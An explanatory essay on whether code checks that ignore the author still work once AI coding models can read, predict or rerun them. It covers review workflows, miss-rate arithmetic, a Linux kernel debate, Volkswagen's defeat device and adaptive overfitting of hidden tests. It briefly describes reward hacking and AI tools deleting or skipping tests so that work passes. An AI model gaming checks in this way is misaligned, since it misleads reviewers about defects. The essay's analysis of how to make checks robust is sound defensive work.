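# Whether code checks that ignore the author suffice once the author can predict them

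## How code is checked, and how an author can come to predict the checks

Software teams rarely let a programmer change a shared program directly. Instead, the programmer submits a proposed change, called a pull request, which the team accepts only after automated tools, and usually a colleague, have examined it. Each step the change must pass is a check. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) dates the present combination of automated checks and human approval to the 2010s, when people still wrote nearly all the code.

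AI models now write much of the code. At the software company studied in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), pull requests labelled as AI-authored rose from almost none to about 90% of the total by April 2026. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 54,000 to 162,000 merged pull requests per quarter and puts traceable AI use at 17% by the end of its period. That figure is a minimum, since some AI use leaves no trace.

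Most code checks work the same way no matter who wrote the change. But a model may have been trained against similar checks, can often read the ones a project uses, and can run them many times before submitting anything. Whether these checks still catch enough under those conditions depends on what each one can catch.

### From pull request to merge

Suppose an online shop wants to let customers download invoices. A developer writes a function that takes an invoice number and returns the file, adds two tests, and opens a pull request. On GitHub, where many projects keep their code, administrators can require that specified automated checks succeed and a set number of reviewers approve before a change merges into the official version of a program, as GitHub's *About protected branches* explains. Both requirements are optional. Some projects let authors merge their own work without approval,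 according to *Test Code Review in the Era of GitHub Actions* (2026).

The order of events varies from firm to firm. *Critique*, by Sadowski, Kurnia and Rohlfs, describes Google's. When an author uploads a draft, static analyzers look for defects in the source code without running it. The author reads their findings, revises the code, and asks for a review. That request triggers the tests, which use too many resources to run on every draft. Reviewers then comment, the author replies or changes the code, the reviewers approve it, and the automated checks run again before the change goes in. The author therefore sees the results of the automated checks before any reviewer does, and can try again as often as needed. Google also built the process on trust between colleagues. For example, it does not require another round of review to confirm that an author has dealt with minor comments.

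Tests run the program on chosen inputs and compare the results with expected ones. In the shop's case, one test requests an existing invoice and checks that the file is returned, and the other requests a number that does not exist and checks for an error. Both can pass even if any customer can get a stranger's invoice by typing in its number. Around 1970, the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra observed that testing can reveal bugs but never prove that there are none. *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* describes the exceptions he allowed. A function with a small, finite set of inputs can be tested on all of them, and a test does show whether the program works correctly for the inputs it covers. Beyond those exceptions, a pass shows little more than that the chosen examples gave the results the test's writer expected, and those expectations may be wrong. *AI-driven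 Software Development* (2026) identifies a particular risk when one model writes both the code and its tests in the same working context, because a single mistaken assumption can then shape both.

The static analyzer would catch a different fault. If the invoice number went straight into a file path, an attacker could enter a crafted "number" and fetch another file from the server. An analyzer that traces how data moves through a program can flag that. It works from patterns that people have written as rules. *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning for Vulnerability Detection* (2026) notes that such rules have trouble with unstated constraints that span several functions, such as when one function checks a value and another uses it by a different route. No general rule set contains the fact that an invoice belongs to one customer, because that fact is specific to the shop. Analyzers also raise false alarms,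 and they miss problems that people find. *A Roadmap on Modern Code Review* (2024) cites earlier work in which the analyzer PMD addressed only about 16% of the issues found in manual review.

The remaining check is the reviewer, who can ask who is allowed to download what. According to freeCodeCamp's *What Google Taught Me About Code Reviews*, Google tells its reviewers to consider design, functionality and complexity, and mostly expects the author to have tested the change already. The programmer Glyph, in *What Is Code Review For?*, cites a limit of about 400 lines that a person can review with full concentration, and concludes that teams should catch bugs with tests, linters (simple analyzers for style and common mistakes) and security scanners rather than review, which should pass on knowledge. This seems right for repetitive errors, but neither the tests nor the scanner would report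 the invoice fault, so it ships if the reviewer misses it too. Often no one but the author reviews a change. In the data behind *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, someone other than the author formally reviewed about 80% of the pull requests without traceable AI use, and the rate for AI ones was typically lower, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points.

### Verdicts with and without the author

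An author-agnostic check gives a change x a verdict g(x), pass or fail, that depends only on the change. A test run is a simple example, because the same code gets the same result whoever wrote it. An author-aware check gives a verdict g(x, a) that also depends on the author a, which covers both who or what wrote the change and what that author has seen of the check. A team that adds secret tests because a model could read the existing ones has therefore made its checking author-aware.

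Real projects mix author-agnostic and author-aware checks. GitHub's branch rules exempt administrators by default, and a project can require approval from someone other than the last person to edit a change. According to GitHub's *Security validation for third-party coding agents* (2026), since June 2026 GitHub has automatically run the analyzer CodeQL on code that agents such as Claude and OpenAI Codex write on the site, checked newly added dependencies, and searched for leaked passwords and keys. The CodeQL scan is author-agnostic because its findings on a given piece of code do not depend on who wrote it, but the rule for when it runs automatically is author-aware.

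Human reviewers have probably never fully ignored who wrote the code. Glyph describes reviewers who look for old habits in a veteran's code and gaps in test coverage in a beginner's, and who relax about a type of mistake once a colleague has stopped making it. He thinks this fails with language models, whose errors don't match a level of experience and which don't learn from review as a colleague would. GitHub also gives advice specific to reviewing AI-generated code, such as watching for tests that the tool has deleted or skipped instead of fixing the code.

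### How a model comes to predict a verdict

An author models a check when it can predict the check's verdict before submitting. A model can learn to do this most directly through training that rewards it for passing the check. In reinforcement learning, a model tries things, receives a numerical reward, and shifts towards whatever earned more of it. *Introducing Composer 2.5*, from the AI code editor company Cursor, describes one such exercise. An agent removes a feature from a working codebase, the model in training has to rebuild it, and the codebase's tests supply the reward. The reward can also come from human preferences. OpenAI (2025) trained codex-1, the model behind its first Codex cloud agent, to match human style and preferences in pull requests and to keep running tests until they passed.

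The clearest example concerns a much smaller verdict, a programmer's decision to accept or ignore a suggested edit. In *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain gave their model a reward of 0.75 when the user accepted a suggestion, −0.25 when the user did not, and 0 when it suggested nothing. If the chance of acceptance is q, the average reward for showing a suggestion is 0.75q − 0.25(1 − q) = q − 0.25. This is positive only when q is above 25%, so to score well the model must in effect predict whether a suggestion will clear that threshold before the user sees it. The new model made 21% fewer suggestions than the old one, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. Jackson and colleagues write that the model "presumably" forms an internal estimate of acceptance. They did not examine the model's internals to confirm this, but such an estimate would produce the behaviour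 they saw.

A model can also read the check. Codex works in a container that holds the user's code, which will often include the project's tests. The Decoder's *OpenAI launches Codex autonomous AI agents for software development* also describes text files named AGENTS.md that give it the project's testing conventions, code structure and style of pull-request message. Tests that the author can read or run while working are called visible tests, and tests of the same requirements that the author never sees are called held-out tests. A model can still fail a test it has read. *Self-Execution Simulation Improves Coding Models* (Maimon, Yoran and colleagues, 2026) reports that when Qwen3-32B was given programming-contest problems with sample tests printed in the problem statement, its first attempt passed those tests only 56.3% of the time.

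An author that can run the checks repeatedly hardly needs to predict them. GitHub's coding agent runs the project's tests and linter, CodeQL and an AI review, and tries to fix what they report before it asks for human review, according to GitHub's *Configure Copilot coding agent’s validation tools* (2026). A related feature for repairing security warnings reruns the original analysis to confirm that the warning has gone, and only then opens the pull request, according to GitHub's *Agentic autofix for code scanning alerts in public preview* (2026). The author therefore already knows the automated result when it formally submits the code. *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (2026) warns that in such a loop "the analyzer's blind spot becomes the system's".

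A model has general knowledge of common checking tools even without access to a particular project's checks. *A Survey of Vibe Coding with Large Language Models* (2025) collects results in which models ranked analyzer warnings by importance with 69–81% accuracy. These results are better evidence that models are familiar with the tools than that they can predict what the tools will report. *Checkstyle+* (2025) cites a comparison in which ordinary linters applied style rules more reliably than models, except where a rule depended on context. Predicting what a program will do is closer to predicting whether it will pass a test. Maimon and colleagues trained models to predict a program's output step by step without running it. On its own solutions to contest problems, Meta's model CWM was right on the first try 58% of the time on one problem set and 69% on another before this training, and between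 80% and 89% after it. The programs were single files, and heavy arithmetic remained a weak point, so the figures do not carry over to a large codebase. CWM is small by the standards of late 2026, so its score is better read as a minimum for what current models can do on programs of this kind.

None of these routes requires an intent to deceive. Maimon and colleagues used the skill to pick the best of several candidate solutions and to repair faulty ones, and the share of problems solved went up. People learn to predict checks too. Google found evidence that developers learn from analyzer warnings and stop writing the patterns that trigger them, which most teams would call a success. Some models do use what they know of a test to pass it without doing the task, a behaviour known as reward hacking, but being able to predict a test does not mean a model will do this.

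### When checks suffice

Whether a set of checks suffices depends on what gets through. Treat the whole chain, from tests to reviewer, as a single check, and let p be the share of submitted changes that are defective. The miss rate m is the share of defective changes that the check lets through, and the false-alarm rate f is the share of good changes that it blocks. Out of all submissions, a fraction pm is defective and passes, and a fraction (1 − p)(1 − f) is good and passes. The chance that a passed change is defective is therefore

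pm / (pm + (1 − p)(1 − f)).

With p = 0.2, f = 0.1 and m = 0.3, this comes to 0.06 / 0.78, or 7.7%. If m rises to 0.6 and nothing else changes, it comes to 0.12 / 0.84, or 14.3%. These values, like all those in the table below, are illustrative. A team can call its checks sufficient when this share and the number of defects it represents stay below what the team can tolerate.

The miss rate, m, matters because AI raises the volume of changes. With 100 changes a week and m = 0.3, the checks miss 6 defects a week. With 200 changes a week and m = 0.6, they miss 24. The number of missed defects quadruples because the volume and the miss rate both double.

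| Case | Changes a week | p | m | Changes that pass | Defective among them | Share defective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 78 | 6 | 7.7% |
| Miss rate doubles | 100 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 84 | 12 | 14.3% |
| Miss rate and volume double | 200 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 168 | 24 | 14.3% |
| Author repairs ten defects the check would have caught | 100 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 87 | 6 | 6.9% |

At the company that He and colleagues studied, pull requests per developer doubled and the total rose 3.1-fold, while the pool of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share reviewed by AI rose from about 19% to about 84%. There is no sign in their data that the miss rate also doubled. Reversals of earlier changes did not grow as a share of all pull requests, although the number per developer rose. He and colleagues caution that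 reversals are a coarse measure that misses many defects, so a moderate rise in m could have gone unnoticed.

The miss rate m of an author-agnostic check can depend on the author. The verdict g(x) is fixed for each change, but m is an average over the defective changes that a particular author submits, and these may differ between authors. *AIRA* (2026) argues, without reporting a measured rate, that AI-written code tends to fail quietly, by suppressing errors and continuing to run, and that ordinary review is not calibrated for this because people produce such faults less often. If this is right, the same check has a higher miss rate for a model than for a person, even when the model has no information about the check.

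An author that can predict the check changes m in another way, and the last row of the table matters here. Suppose the check would catch 14 of 20 defective changes. If the author predicts the verdicts and properly repairs ten of those 14, ten defective changes remain, six of which pass. The miss rate doubles to 0.6, but no more defects get through than before. If the author instead reworks six of the 14 until they pass but leaves them defective, the miss rate is again 0.6, but 12 defects get through. The share of changes that pass rises from 78% to 87% in the first case and to 84% in the second, so a team that watches only its pass rate would see an improvement either way.

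## Two opposed views: judge only the change, or weigh the author too

Some programmers think a team should judge only the code change and treat a model's code exactly like a person's. Others think the author is evidence too, and that passing a check should count for less when the author could practise against it.

### How opinion divides

For *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) gathered 38,709 Reddit threads, blog posts and articles and drew a random sample of 3,100 from 2025 and 2026. Language models labelled the claims in each document and attached a verbatim quotation to every label. The researchers told some models to read neutrally, some to look for ways AI weakens review, and some to look for ways AI strengthens it. They then used about 4,800 labels to build, largely by hand, a diagram of 26 factors joined by 67 cause-and-effect links.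 They did not count how many people hold each view, and their sources lean towards vocal early adopters and companies with tools to sell.

The practitioners say that agents produce changes faster than a team can add reviewers, so each change gets a quicker reading. They also say that AI-written code tends to look clean and conventional, and one warned that "polish can lower the reviewer's guard". There may also be nobody who can explain why the code works as it does, so the reviewer has to reconstruct the intent. Other reviewers are suspicious of AI-written code and read every line, which takes longer but, they say, finds more. Three of the 67 links stayed in dispute: whether fully automated review helps or harms code quality, whether it helps or harms security, and whether review policies shorten or lengthen the wait for approval. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that a team's expertise and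 process determine whether AI makes its reviews better or worse. If so, people who report opposite experiences may both be right about their own teams.

*Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey that put matched questions about human-authored and AI-authored pull requests to 239 practitioners in 31 countries. Of these, 61.1% said they require more evidence before approving an AI-authored change than a human-authored one, 27.6% about the same, and 11.3% less. The respondents came from open-source projects and LinkedIn and described their own habits, so the figures are a rough guide. They suggest that most reviewers already weigh the author, while a sizeable minority say they apply the same standard to both.

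### The case for judging only the change

Whether a change is defective depends on the change and on what the program is supposed to do. A computer runs the online shop's invoice function the same way no matter who or what wrote it. If the function never checks that an invoice belongs to the customer, anyone can download a stranger's invoice.

Some of the clearest statements of this view come from maintainers of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, who decide which changes to accept into their parts of it. In January 2026 they argued on the project's mailing list over a draft document called *Provide guidelines for tool-generated content*. Maintainer Steven Rostedt asked, "If the AI code is decent, why reject it?" Ted Ts'o, another senior kernel developer, had written in November 2025 that poor AI contributions are "no different from any other kind of low quality contributions".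 Dave Hansen thought the existing rules were holding, but acknowledged that this could change any day if a new tool made it easier to flood the maintainers.

Lorenzo Stoakes, who helps maintain the kernel's memory management, answered Rostedt's question: "Because it takes time to review to determine that it's decent". Rostedt had said that maintainers could easily find technical reasons to refuse bad AI code. Stoakes replied that someone has to read the code to find those reasons, and that submitters can now produce it much faster than maintainers can read it. This is a good reply, because knowing that decent code deserves acceptance does not help a maintainer with forty unread patches choose which to open first.

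A second argument is that nobody can say reliably who the author is. *On the use of LLM assistants for kernel development* (Corbet, 2025), published on the Linux news site LWN, reports that a language model wrote an entire patch in Linux 6.15, including its description, which was submitted under the name of the kernel developer Sasha Levin. Levin reviewed the patch before submission, but the maintainer who accepted it learned of the model's part only later, and was surprised. Levin asked whether a programmer who uses code completion should have to disclose it, and Rostedt suggested drawing the line where AI creates an algorithm. Even a ban would need to define what it covers, because developers have used neural networks since 2018 to pick which bug fixes to carry over into older, long-supported kernels, as Ts'o points out in LWN's *Quote of the week*.

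Labels also depend on honesty. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux and still leads its development, told Stoakes that "the AI slop people aren't going to document their patches as such". If he is right, a stricter check for labelled code would fall mainly on people who tell the truth, and would give them a reason to stop. Torvalds wanted the guidelines to call AI "just a tool" and add nothing more. Stoakes accepted that many senders of bad patches ignore the rules, but argued that others try to follow them and would change their behaviour.

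Torvalds's point is strongest where strangers submit code, as in open source. A company that runs its own coding agents can record which changes the agents wrote, as the firm that He and colleagues studied evidently does. Even there, someone has to decide whether the author is the agent or the person who submits its change. In a sample of 2,860 public repositories, Agarwal and colleagues found that in the average project, the submitter was the only human to examine the change in 40.1% of agent-written pull requests, against 21.5% of human-written ones. If the agent is the author, those submitters count as independent reviewers and independent review has become more common, but if the agent is a tool, they were checking their own work and independent review has fallen sharply.

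Supporters of this view also say that the submitter answers for the change, so the tool does not matter. As Levin put it, "AI doesn't send patches on its own - humans do". Kernel contributors sign off each patch, and Rostedt proposed that the signature also mean they understand the code and can fix it. Other projects have adopted similar rules. *To Ban or not to Ban?* (2026) quotes the database project CloudNativePG, for which "The AI generated it" is "never an acceptable answer". Of the AI policies in *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]* (2026), 43.4% expressly make contributors accountable for what they submit.

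Making someone responsible for a change helps only if that person can act on that responsibility. David Hildenbrand, another kernel developer, worried that contributors who cannot explain a patch would simply pass his questions to the model that wrote it. In a 2026 post, Corbet, who looks after the kernel's documentation, described a newcomer who sent a large batch of machine-generated documentation and did not answer reviewers' sharp questions. Some changes have no human submitter. *You can contribute if you* (2026) calls accountability "unassignable" when an agent submits work without human direction, and recommends that projects require a human operator to accept accountability. A signature also doesn't reveal defects unless the signer looked for them.

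The remaining argument is that people game checks too. While defending an AI tool that reviews kernel patches, Torvalds remarked in July 2026 that "it's not like natural intelligence is always all that great either", according to Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds rebukes anti-AI stances in the Linux kernel code review process*. Human engineers have built products that detected when they were being tested, including a car, which is the best-documented case.

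### Volkswagen and the published test

In 2006 Volkswagen was designing a diesel engine for the United States, where stricter limits on nitrogen oxides, a group of air pollutants, were about to take effect. In a statement of facts attached to its plea agreement with the Justice Department, the company later admitted that supervisors realised they could not build a car that met the limits and that enough people would buy. They had engineers write software to pass the emissions test instead.

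Regulators measured emissions on a dynamometer, a set of rollers that lets a car run while standing still. The car followed a fixed pattern of speeds, called a drive cycle, which the regulators had published. Volkswagen's software recognised those cycles and, during a test, ran the emission controls so that the car met the limits. At other times it cut the controls back. The statement gives the resulting emissions as up to 35 times the permitted amount, while *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), gives up to 40 times.

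Some cars developed hardware faults in 2012, and the engineers suspected that these cars were staying in test mode on the road, which strained the exhaust system. They changed the software so that cars started in road mode and switched to test mode only when they detected a test. They also made the software check whether the steering wheel was being turned, since nobody turns it on a dynamometer.

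Several employees objected. In May 2006 an engineer warned colleagues that a function borrowed from Audi was "pure" cycle-beating and that they could not use it in that form. That autumn, lower-level engineers raised the matter with a supervisor, who decided to go ahead and told them, in substance, not to get caught. The regulators also did not rely on the dynamometer alone. Manufacturers had to describe and justify every device that altered the emission controls, and a Volkswagen representative signed a statement that the cars complied. About 590,000 cars still reached American buyers, even though a named party was accountable for them.

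Testing cars on the road exposed the software. The road measurements that researchers at West Virginia University published in March 2014 differed widely from the dynamometer results. Volkswagen employees gave regulators false technical explanations for more than 18 months, as the Justice Department's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion* (2017) recounts.

Both sides can use the Volkswagen case. Those who would judge only the product can point out that people committed the fraud, that it exploited a fixed and published test, and that a test under other conditions revealed it without anyone having to suspect Volkswagen in particular. The EPA then told all manufacturers that it would add tests designed to find such software, according to Fleet Maintenance's *EPA sends Notice of Violation of the Clean Air Act to Volkswagen*. Those who would weigh the author can point to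 the settlement, which placed Volkswagen under an independent monitor and required it to test its cars on the road with portable equipment.

The comparison with AI has limits. Volkswagen's scheme took years of deliberate work by many people, who left emails and had to overrule colleagues. A model whose training rewards it for passing tests could learn to fit those tests without anyone planning it, and with no engineer there to object. But most faulty code that passes a weak test contains nothing that detects the test. One fraud also can't show how often people or models game their checks.

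### The case for weighing the author

Those who want to weigh the author can accept that a program behaves the same whoever wrote it. If a team knew everything a program would do, it wouldn't need to know who wrote it. But the two tests of the shop's invoice function cover only two invoice numbers, so the team has to guess how the function handles the rest. The way the author arrived at code that passes affects how well those passes support the guess.

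A check's miss rate depends on how many attempts the author can make. Suppose a check wrongly passes 5% of defective attempts at some task. An author that submits a single defective attempt gets it through 5% of the time. If attempts are independent, an author that can make 20 defective attempts and submits the first that passes gets one through with probability 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Now suppose that every attempt is defective on a fifth of tasks, every attempt is good on the rest, and good code always passes. Defective changes then make up 1.2% of the first author's passing changes and 13.8% of the second's, even though both face the same check. The miss rate rises because the author keeps whatever passes, which is selection on the check.

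The assumption of independence matters a great deal here. A failed test usually comes with an error message, and an author that uses the message to correct the fault improves the code, as in the earlier case where ten defects were properly repaired. People also rerun tests until they pass, but twenty attempts might take a programmer several days and a model an hour. Only measurement can settle whether a model's retries mostly repair defects or mostly hide them.

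The effort of writing a patch restrains people in other ways. Stoakes wrote that language models "allow you to send patches end-to-end without expertise", which he considered new. Before, anyone who wanted to send a hundred plausible kernel patches had to learn a good deal about the kernel first. Corbet describes part of the kernel's review process as an "are you serious?" test, because a maintainer needs to know that the submitter will stay to fix problems. Someone who had written many pages about memory management by hand would once have made at least some effort to defend them. Length and polish used to be signs of effort, but text can now have both without much work.

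Reputation works similarly. Ts'o suggested warning contributors that maintainers may start to ignore all their patches if they send AI-written code they don't understand. A programmer who wants to keep contributing has reason to avoid that. A model has no standing in the project to lose, although the person who submits its work does. Glyph concludes from this that teams cannot rely on code review, which he regards as a social process, to check a model's output, and that they should treat code generators "more adversarially" than human colleagues. But he advises teams that notice a model making an error to add an automated test for it, and that test will then apply to everybody's code.

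Programmers and models also differ in how they learn. A programmer learns from tests and reviewers, but also from angry customers and from being woken at night when a program fails. If a model's training rewards only passing tests, it gets no correction for faults the tests miss. This argument is weaker when training rewards more than that. OpenAI also trained codex-1 on human preferences, for example, and a reward could in principle include failures that appear after release. This is a reason to ask how a particular model was trained, rather than only whether the author was an AI.

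### Why faulty AI code can look right

In *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard* (2026), the software engineering professor Diomidis Spinellis argues that a programmer who works on unfamiliar code without AI has to understand it first, or the work will fail. He calls this a "control gate" and thinks it is missing when a model writes the change, because the automated checks can pass without anything comparable testing whether the programmer understands the code. The programmer may then approve the change, sincerely but mistakenly believing that they do.

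Reviewers must therefore judge their own understanding, and Spinellis cites psychological research suggesting that people do this badly. In the Dunning–Kruger effect, people with little skill overestimate their competence, because noticing their mistakes takes the skill they lack. He infers that junior programmers are more at risk of accepting faulty AI code. In the illusion of explanatory depth, people believe they understand a mechanism until they have to explain it. The original experiments asked students about devices such as sewing machines and can openers, but Spinellis thinks the effect could well extend to algorithms and software designs.

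Last, Spinellis argues that the faults themselves differ. People make errors through slips, overload or a misapplied rule, and a colleague who thinks differently will probably notice many of these. A language model builds code out of likely continuations, so its faulty code tends to resemble correct code. He also points to automation bias, the tendency to trust an automated system and check less. In other fields, people given automated advice accept wrong recommendations and overlook problems the system didn't flag. The shop's missing ownership check would be a fault of the second kind, since every line in the function looks fine.

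A supporter of judging only the change could answer that reviewers of a colleague's code never had to pass the control gate either, so they could always approve changes they didn't understand. That is correct, but with a human author at least one person usually had to understand the change well enough to write it. When a programmer accepts a model's work after a quick look, perhaps nobody has understood it. Spinellis's account is weaker on the size of the effect, because he applies findings from other tasks to code review and does not measure how many more faults reviewers miss. His claim is also about how the code reads, so it would apply equally to a person who writes fluent, faulty code.

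Reviewers report giving less weight to tests when a model wrote the change. Rahman and colleagues asked reviewers what most often convinces them that they have verified a change enough to approve it. For human-authored changes, 41.0% chose tests that cover the risky behaviour, and 28.5% chose being able to reason through all the critical cases themselves. For AI-authored changes, 23.8% chose tests and 55.2% chose their own reasoning. The survey cannot show whether reviewers reduce the weight they give tests by the right amount, or whether they do so when they are busy.

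### Reviewers looked at the author before AI

Reviewers usually take the author into account, so treating AI-written code "like any other contribution" would mean doing the same. Rahman and colleagues summarise earlier research that links a pull request's acceptance to its size and test results, and to the author's project membership and record of contributions. Membership often brings the right to merge changes. Waiting times also vary with the relationship between author and reviewer. These are correlations, and experienced members may simply write better code, but the survey respondents say they use such cues deliberately. For human-authored changes, 77.9% said the author's track record affects their initial trust, and 72.5% said the author's familiarity with that part of the program does. For AI-authored changes, 57.5% named the general expertise of the person who prompted the model,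 44.1% named that person's familiarity with that part of the program, and 32.3% named the reputation of the AI tool.

Kernel developers have judged tools by their record too. Hansen thought, for example, that a maintainer could fairly refuse a patch from checkpatch, a script that finds and can fix style problems, because the script had "burned me too many times" in a particular file. Maintainers also judge people this way. Ts'o notes that they quietly ignore certain contributors who are known for low-priority patches, and that they once ignored every patch from the University of Minnesota after what he calls "gross abuse".

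Even the kernel developers who call AI just another tool do not want review to ignore the author entirely. Rostedt wants submitters to prove that they understand their code, and Stoakes agreed "wholeheartedly". They disagree about whether a model's involvement justifies suspicion before anyone has read the patch. The Linux kernel documentation's *Kernel Guidelines for Tool-Generated Content* now leaves this to each maintainer, who may treat such a patch normally, examine it more closely or reject it outright.

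Ts'o warns that if maintainers who weigh the author cannot tell a newcomer who is still learning from someone sending careless AI output, they will favour people they already know. The project would survive, but good newcomers would struggle to get their changes read. It is also unclear how much labelling a change as human or AI work affects a reviewer's decision. Rahman and colleagues describe an experiment in which Singh and colleagues told 385 developers that a proposed revision came from a person or from an AI. The label had no statistically supported effect on acceptance, whereas more complex code led developers to accept more incorrect revisions. An earlier study of 37 students found slightly lower acceptance for changes labelled as machine-made, though those came from an older repair tool.

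### The factual questions between them

Much of the disagreement would disappear if teams knew how models and people compare on p, their rate of defective submissions, and on the miss rate m. If both rates are about the same, a team gains little by asking who wrote a change. If m is much higher for models, a pass is weaker evidence that a change is free of defects when a model wrote it. Information about the author is also useful only if the team can get it and act on it.

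| Factual question | Answer that supports judging only the change | Answer that supports weighing the author |
|---|---|---|
| Do models and people make the same kinds of defects? | Yes, in similar proportions, so a check misses a similar share of each | No, and models make more of the kinds that existing checks miss |
| How often does code that passes visible tests fail held-out ones? | About equally often for models and people | More often for models, especially after many attempts |
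| Do reviewers miss more faults in AI-written code? | No, or their suspicion makes up for its polish | Yes, even when they try to be careful |
| Can a team find out who or what wrote a change? | Only when submitters choose to be honest | Yes, for example from the records of its own agents |
| Does knowing the author lead to better decisions? | No, reviewers ignore the label or reject good code | Yes, they find more defects for the extra time spent |

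The answer may differ from check to check. An analyzer might catch a dangerous file path equally well in anyone's code, while a project's tests might let through far more faulty code from a model that had read them than from an author who hadn't. The project's team would then have reason to consider the author when interpreting test results, but not when reading the analyzer's warnings.

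## A third view: build checks that hold whoever the author is

Both sides of this dispute mostly take existing checks as they are. A third view is that a team can keep ignoring who the author is if it designs its checks for the worst author it could face rather than the average one. Coding theorists and cryptographers have worked this way for decades, and some of their methods carry over to software. The weak point is that someone still has to state what the program should do.

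### Average authors and worst authors

Suppose a team's checks miss 30% of the defects its own programmers make. That figure is an average over those programmers' mistakes, and it may be different for an author with other habits. The worst-case miss rate is the highest miss rate m(a) that any possible author a could produce, including one that knows the check thoroughly and submits only defects the check misses. For a fixed, published set of tests, the worst case is 100% if even one defective program passes, because some author could submit only that program. A team can safely ignore the author only if its check has a low worst-case miss rate.

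Coding theory, the study of sending messages over unreliable channels, shows how far the average case and the worst case can differ. Suppose a sender transmits each of 1,000 bits five times and the receiver takes a majority vote. If random noise flips 10% of the 5,000 copies, a bit comes out wrong only when at least three of its five copies flip, which happens to about nine bits. An opponent who flips the same number of copies, 500, but chooses which ones, can flip three copies of each of 166 bits, making all 166 come out wrong.

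Codes built to withstand an opponent make any two valid messages differ in at least d places, so the receiver can correct any (d − 1)/2 errors, rounded down, wherever they fall. However, no code can carry information at a steady rate and still guarantee the exact message once an opponent can choose a quarter of the bits to flip, whereas long codes can keep a steady rate under random noise as long as fewer than half the bits flip.

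Through selection on the check, a model can come to resemble the opponent without intending anything.

Cryptographers have a rule, which Auguste Kerckhoffs proposed in 1883, that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy learns its whole design. Only the key should need to be secret, and the users should be able to change it easily. A model that has read a project's tests and knows the common analyzers is in the enemy's position, whatever its motives. The regulators who tested Volkswagen's cars broke Kerckhoffs's rule, because anyone who knew the published drive cycle could build a car to recognise it. A code check can follow the rule by relying on a small secret that the team can replace, such as a set of hidden tests, or by needing no secret at all.

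### How feedback wears out hidden tests

Suppose the team draws n test cases at random from the situations a program will face, and hides them. An author then submits one program, which fails in a fraction r of those situations. The chance that it passes every test is (1 − r)ⁿ. If r is 1% and n is 1,000, that chance is about 1 in 23,000. This holds for any author who has no information about the draw, however skilled or dishonest.

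The situation changes when the author gets a score and submits again. Organisers of machine-learning competitions ran into this problem early. On Kaggle, which hosts such competitions, teams submit predictions many times and each time see a score computed on the same hidden answers. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2014), in *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis*, and Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, worked out how much such scores can mislead.

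If the author fixes all k submissions in advance, the standard bound says that the probability of any measured failure rate being off by more than ε is at most 2k·exp(−2ε²n). If that probability is held at a small fixed value, the error grows only as √(log k / n). For n = 1,000 and k = 100, this is about 0.07 ignoring constants, or 0.064 with the constants included at 95% confidence.

That bound fails when each submission can depend on earlier scores. An author who picks a program because it did well on these particular tests has picked it partly for its luck with them. If each answer is a single yes or no, there are 2ᵏ possible histories after k answers, and each may lead the author to a different program that the bound has to cover. The logarithm of 2ᵏ is proportional to k, so the error can now grow as √(k/n), which is about 0.32 for the same n and k. A program that fails 5% of the hidden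 tests might really fail 12% of the time if the submissions were fixed in advance, and 37% if they could depend on earlier scores.

Blum and Hardt proved that errors of this size can occur on a leaderboard that returns nearly exact scores. In their simulation, 4,000 hidden labels determined the public score, and the simulated competitor started with random guesses. Using only the returned scores, it produced a final submission that scored much better than chance on those 4,000 labels but no better than chance on 8,000 others.

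An honest analyst can make the same mistake. Dwork and colleagues describe one who has n samples of d attributes, all pure noise. The analyst asks only one yes-or-no question about each attribute, whether its average in the sample is positive, and then combines the answers into one model. None of this looks improper. Every such model has a true score of zero, but the expected score on the sample is √(2/π)·√(d/n), which is about 0.25 with 100 attributes and 1,000 samples.

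Fresh tests for every submission would solve the problem, but 100 submissions would then need 100 times as many tests. Dwork and colleagues show that if random noise is added to each answer, the number of adaptive questions that a data set of size n can safely support grows roughly as n², rather than in proportion to n. Blum and Hardt's method, the Ladder, reports a new score only if it beats the competitor's previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old score. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) explains the proof as pruning a tree of possible histories. Most answers repeat the old score, so far fewer histories can occur.

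| Submissions (n = 1,000 tests) | Fixed in advance: √(log k / n) | Adaptive, exact scores: √(k/n) | Adaptive, Ladder: (log(kn)/n)^⅓ |
|---|---|---|---|
| k = 100 | 0.07 | 0.32 | 0.23 |
| k = 10,000 | 0.10 | above 1, so no guarantee | 0.25 |

The table leaves out constants, so it shows how each error grows more reliably than it shows the error's exact size. The Ladder gives a modest improvement at 100 submissions and a very large one at 10,000.

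The same counting argument suggests a rule for hidden tests of code. Suppose the team returns a single pass or fail for the whole hidden suite and accepts the first program that passes. Until a program passes, the only possible history is an unbroken run of failures, so the author's hundredth submission is whatever it would send after 99 failures, regardless of what the tests contain. With n tests and up to k submissions, the chance of accepting a program that fails in at least a share r of situations is at most k(1 − r)ⁿ. For r = 1%, n = 1,000 and k = 100, that is 0.4%. If the team also names the failed tests, many more histories are possible and this bound no longer applies, but an honest author needs those names to fix the program. Reusing the suite for the next change also adds to the history.

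Hidden tests may wear out much more slowly than the worst case allows. Blum and Hardt replayed 1,785 submissions by 200 teams in a Kaggle competition on photo quality, where 3,600 hidden answers determined the public score. The worst-case formula √(k/n) gives 0.70, but the differences between public and final scores were no larger than chance would produce. Blum and Hardt suggest that people who use the score only to see whether they have clearly improved are in effect applying the Ladder themselves. Dwork and colleagues point to other Kaggle competitions in which the public scores were badly inflated. How fast the tests wear out depends on how the author uses the feedback, so a team that counts on them wearing out slowly is again relying on the author's restraint.

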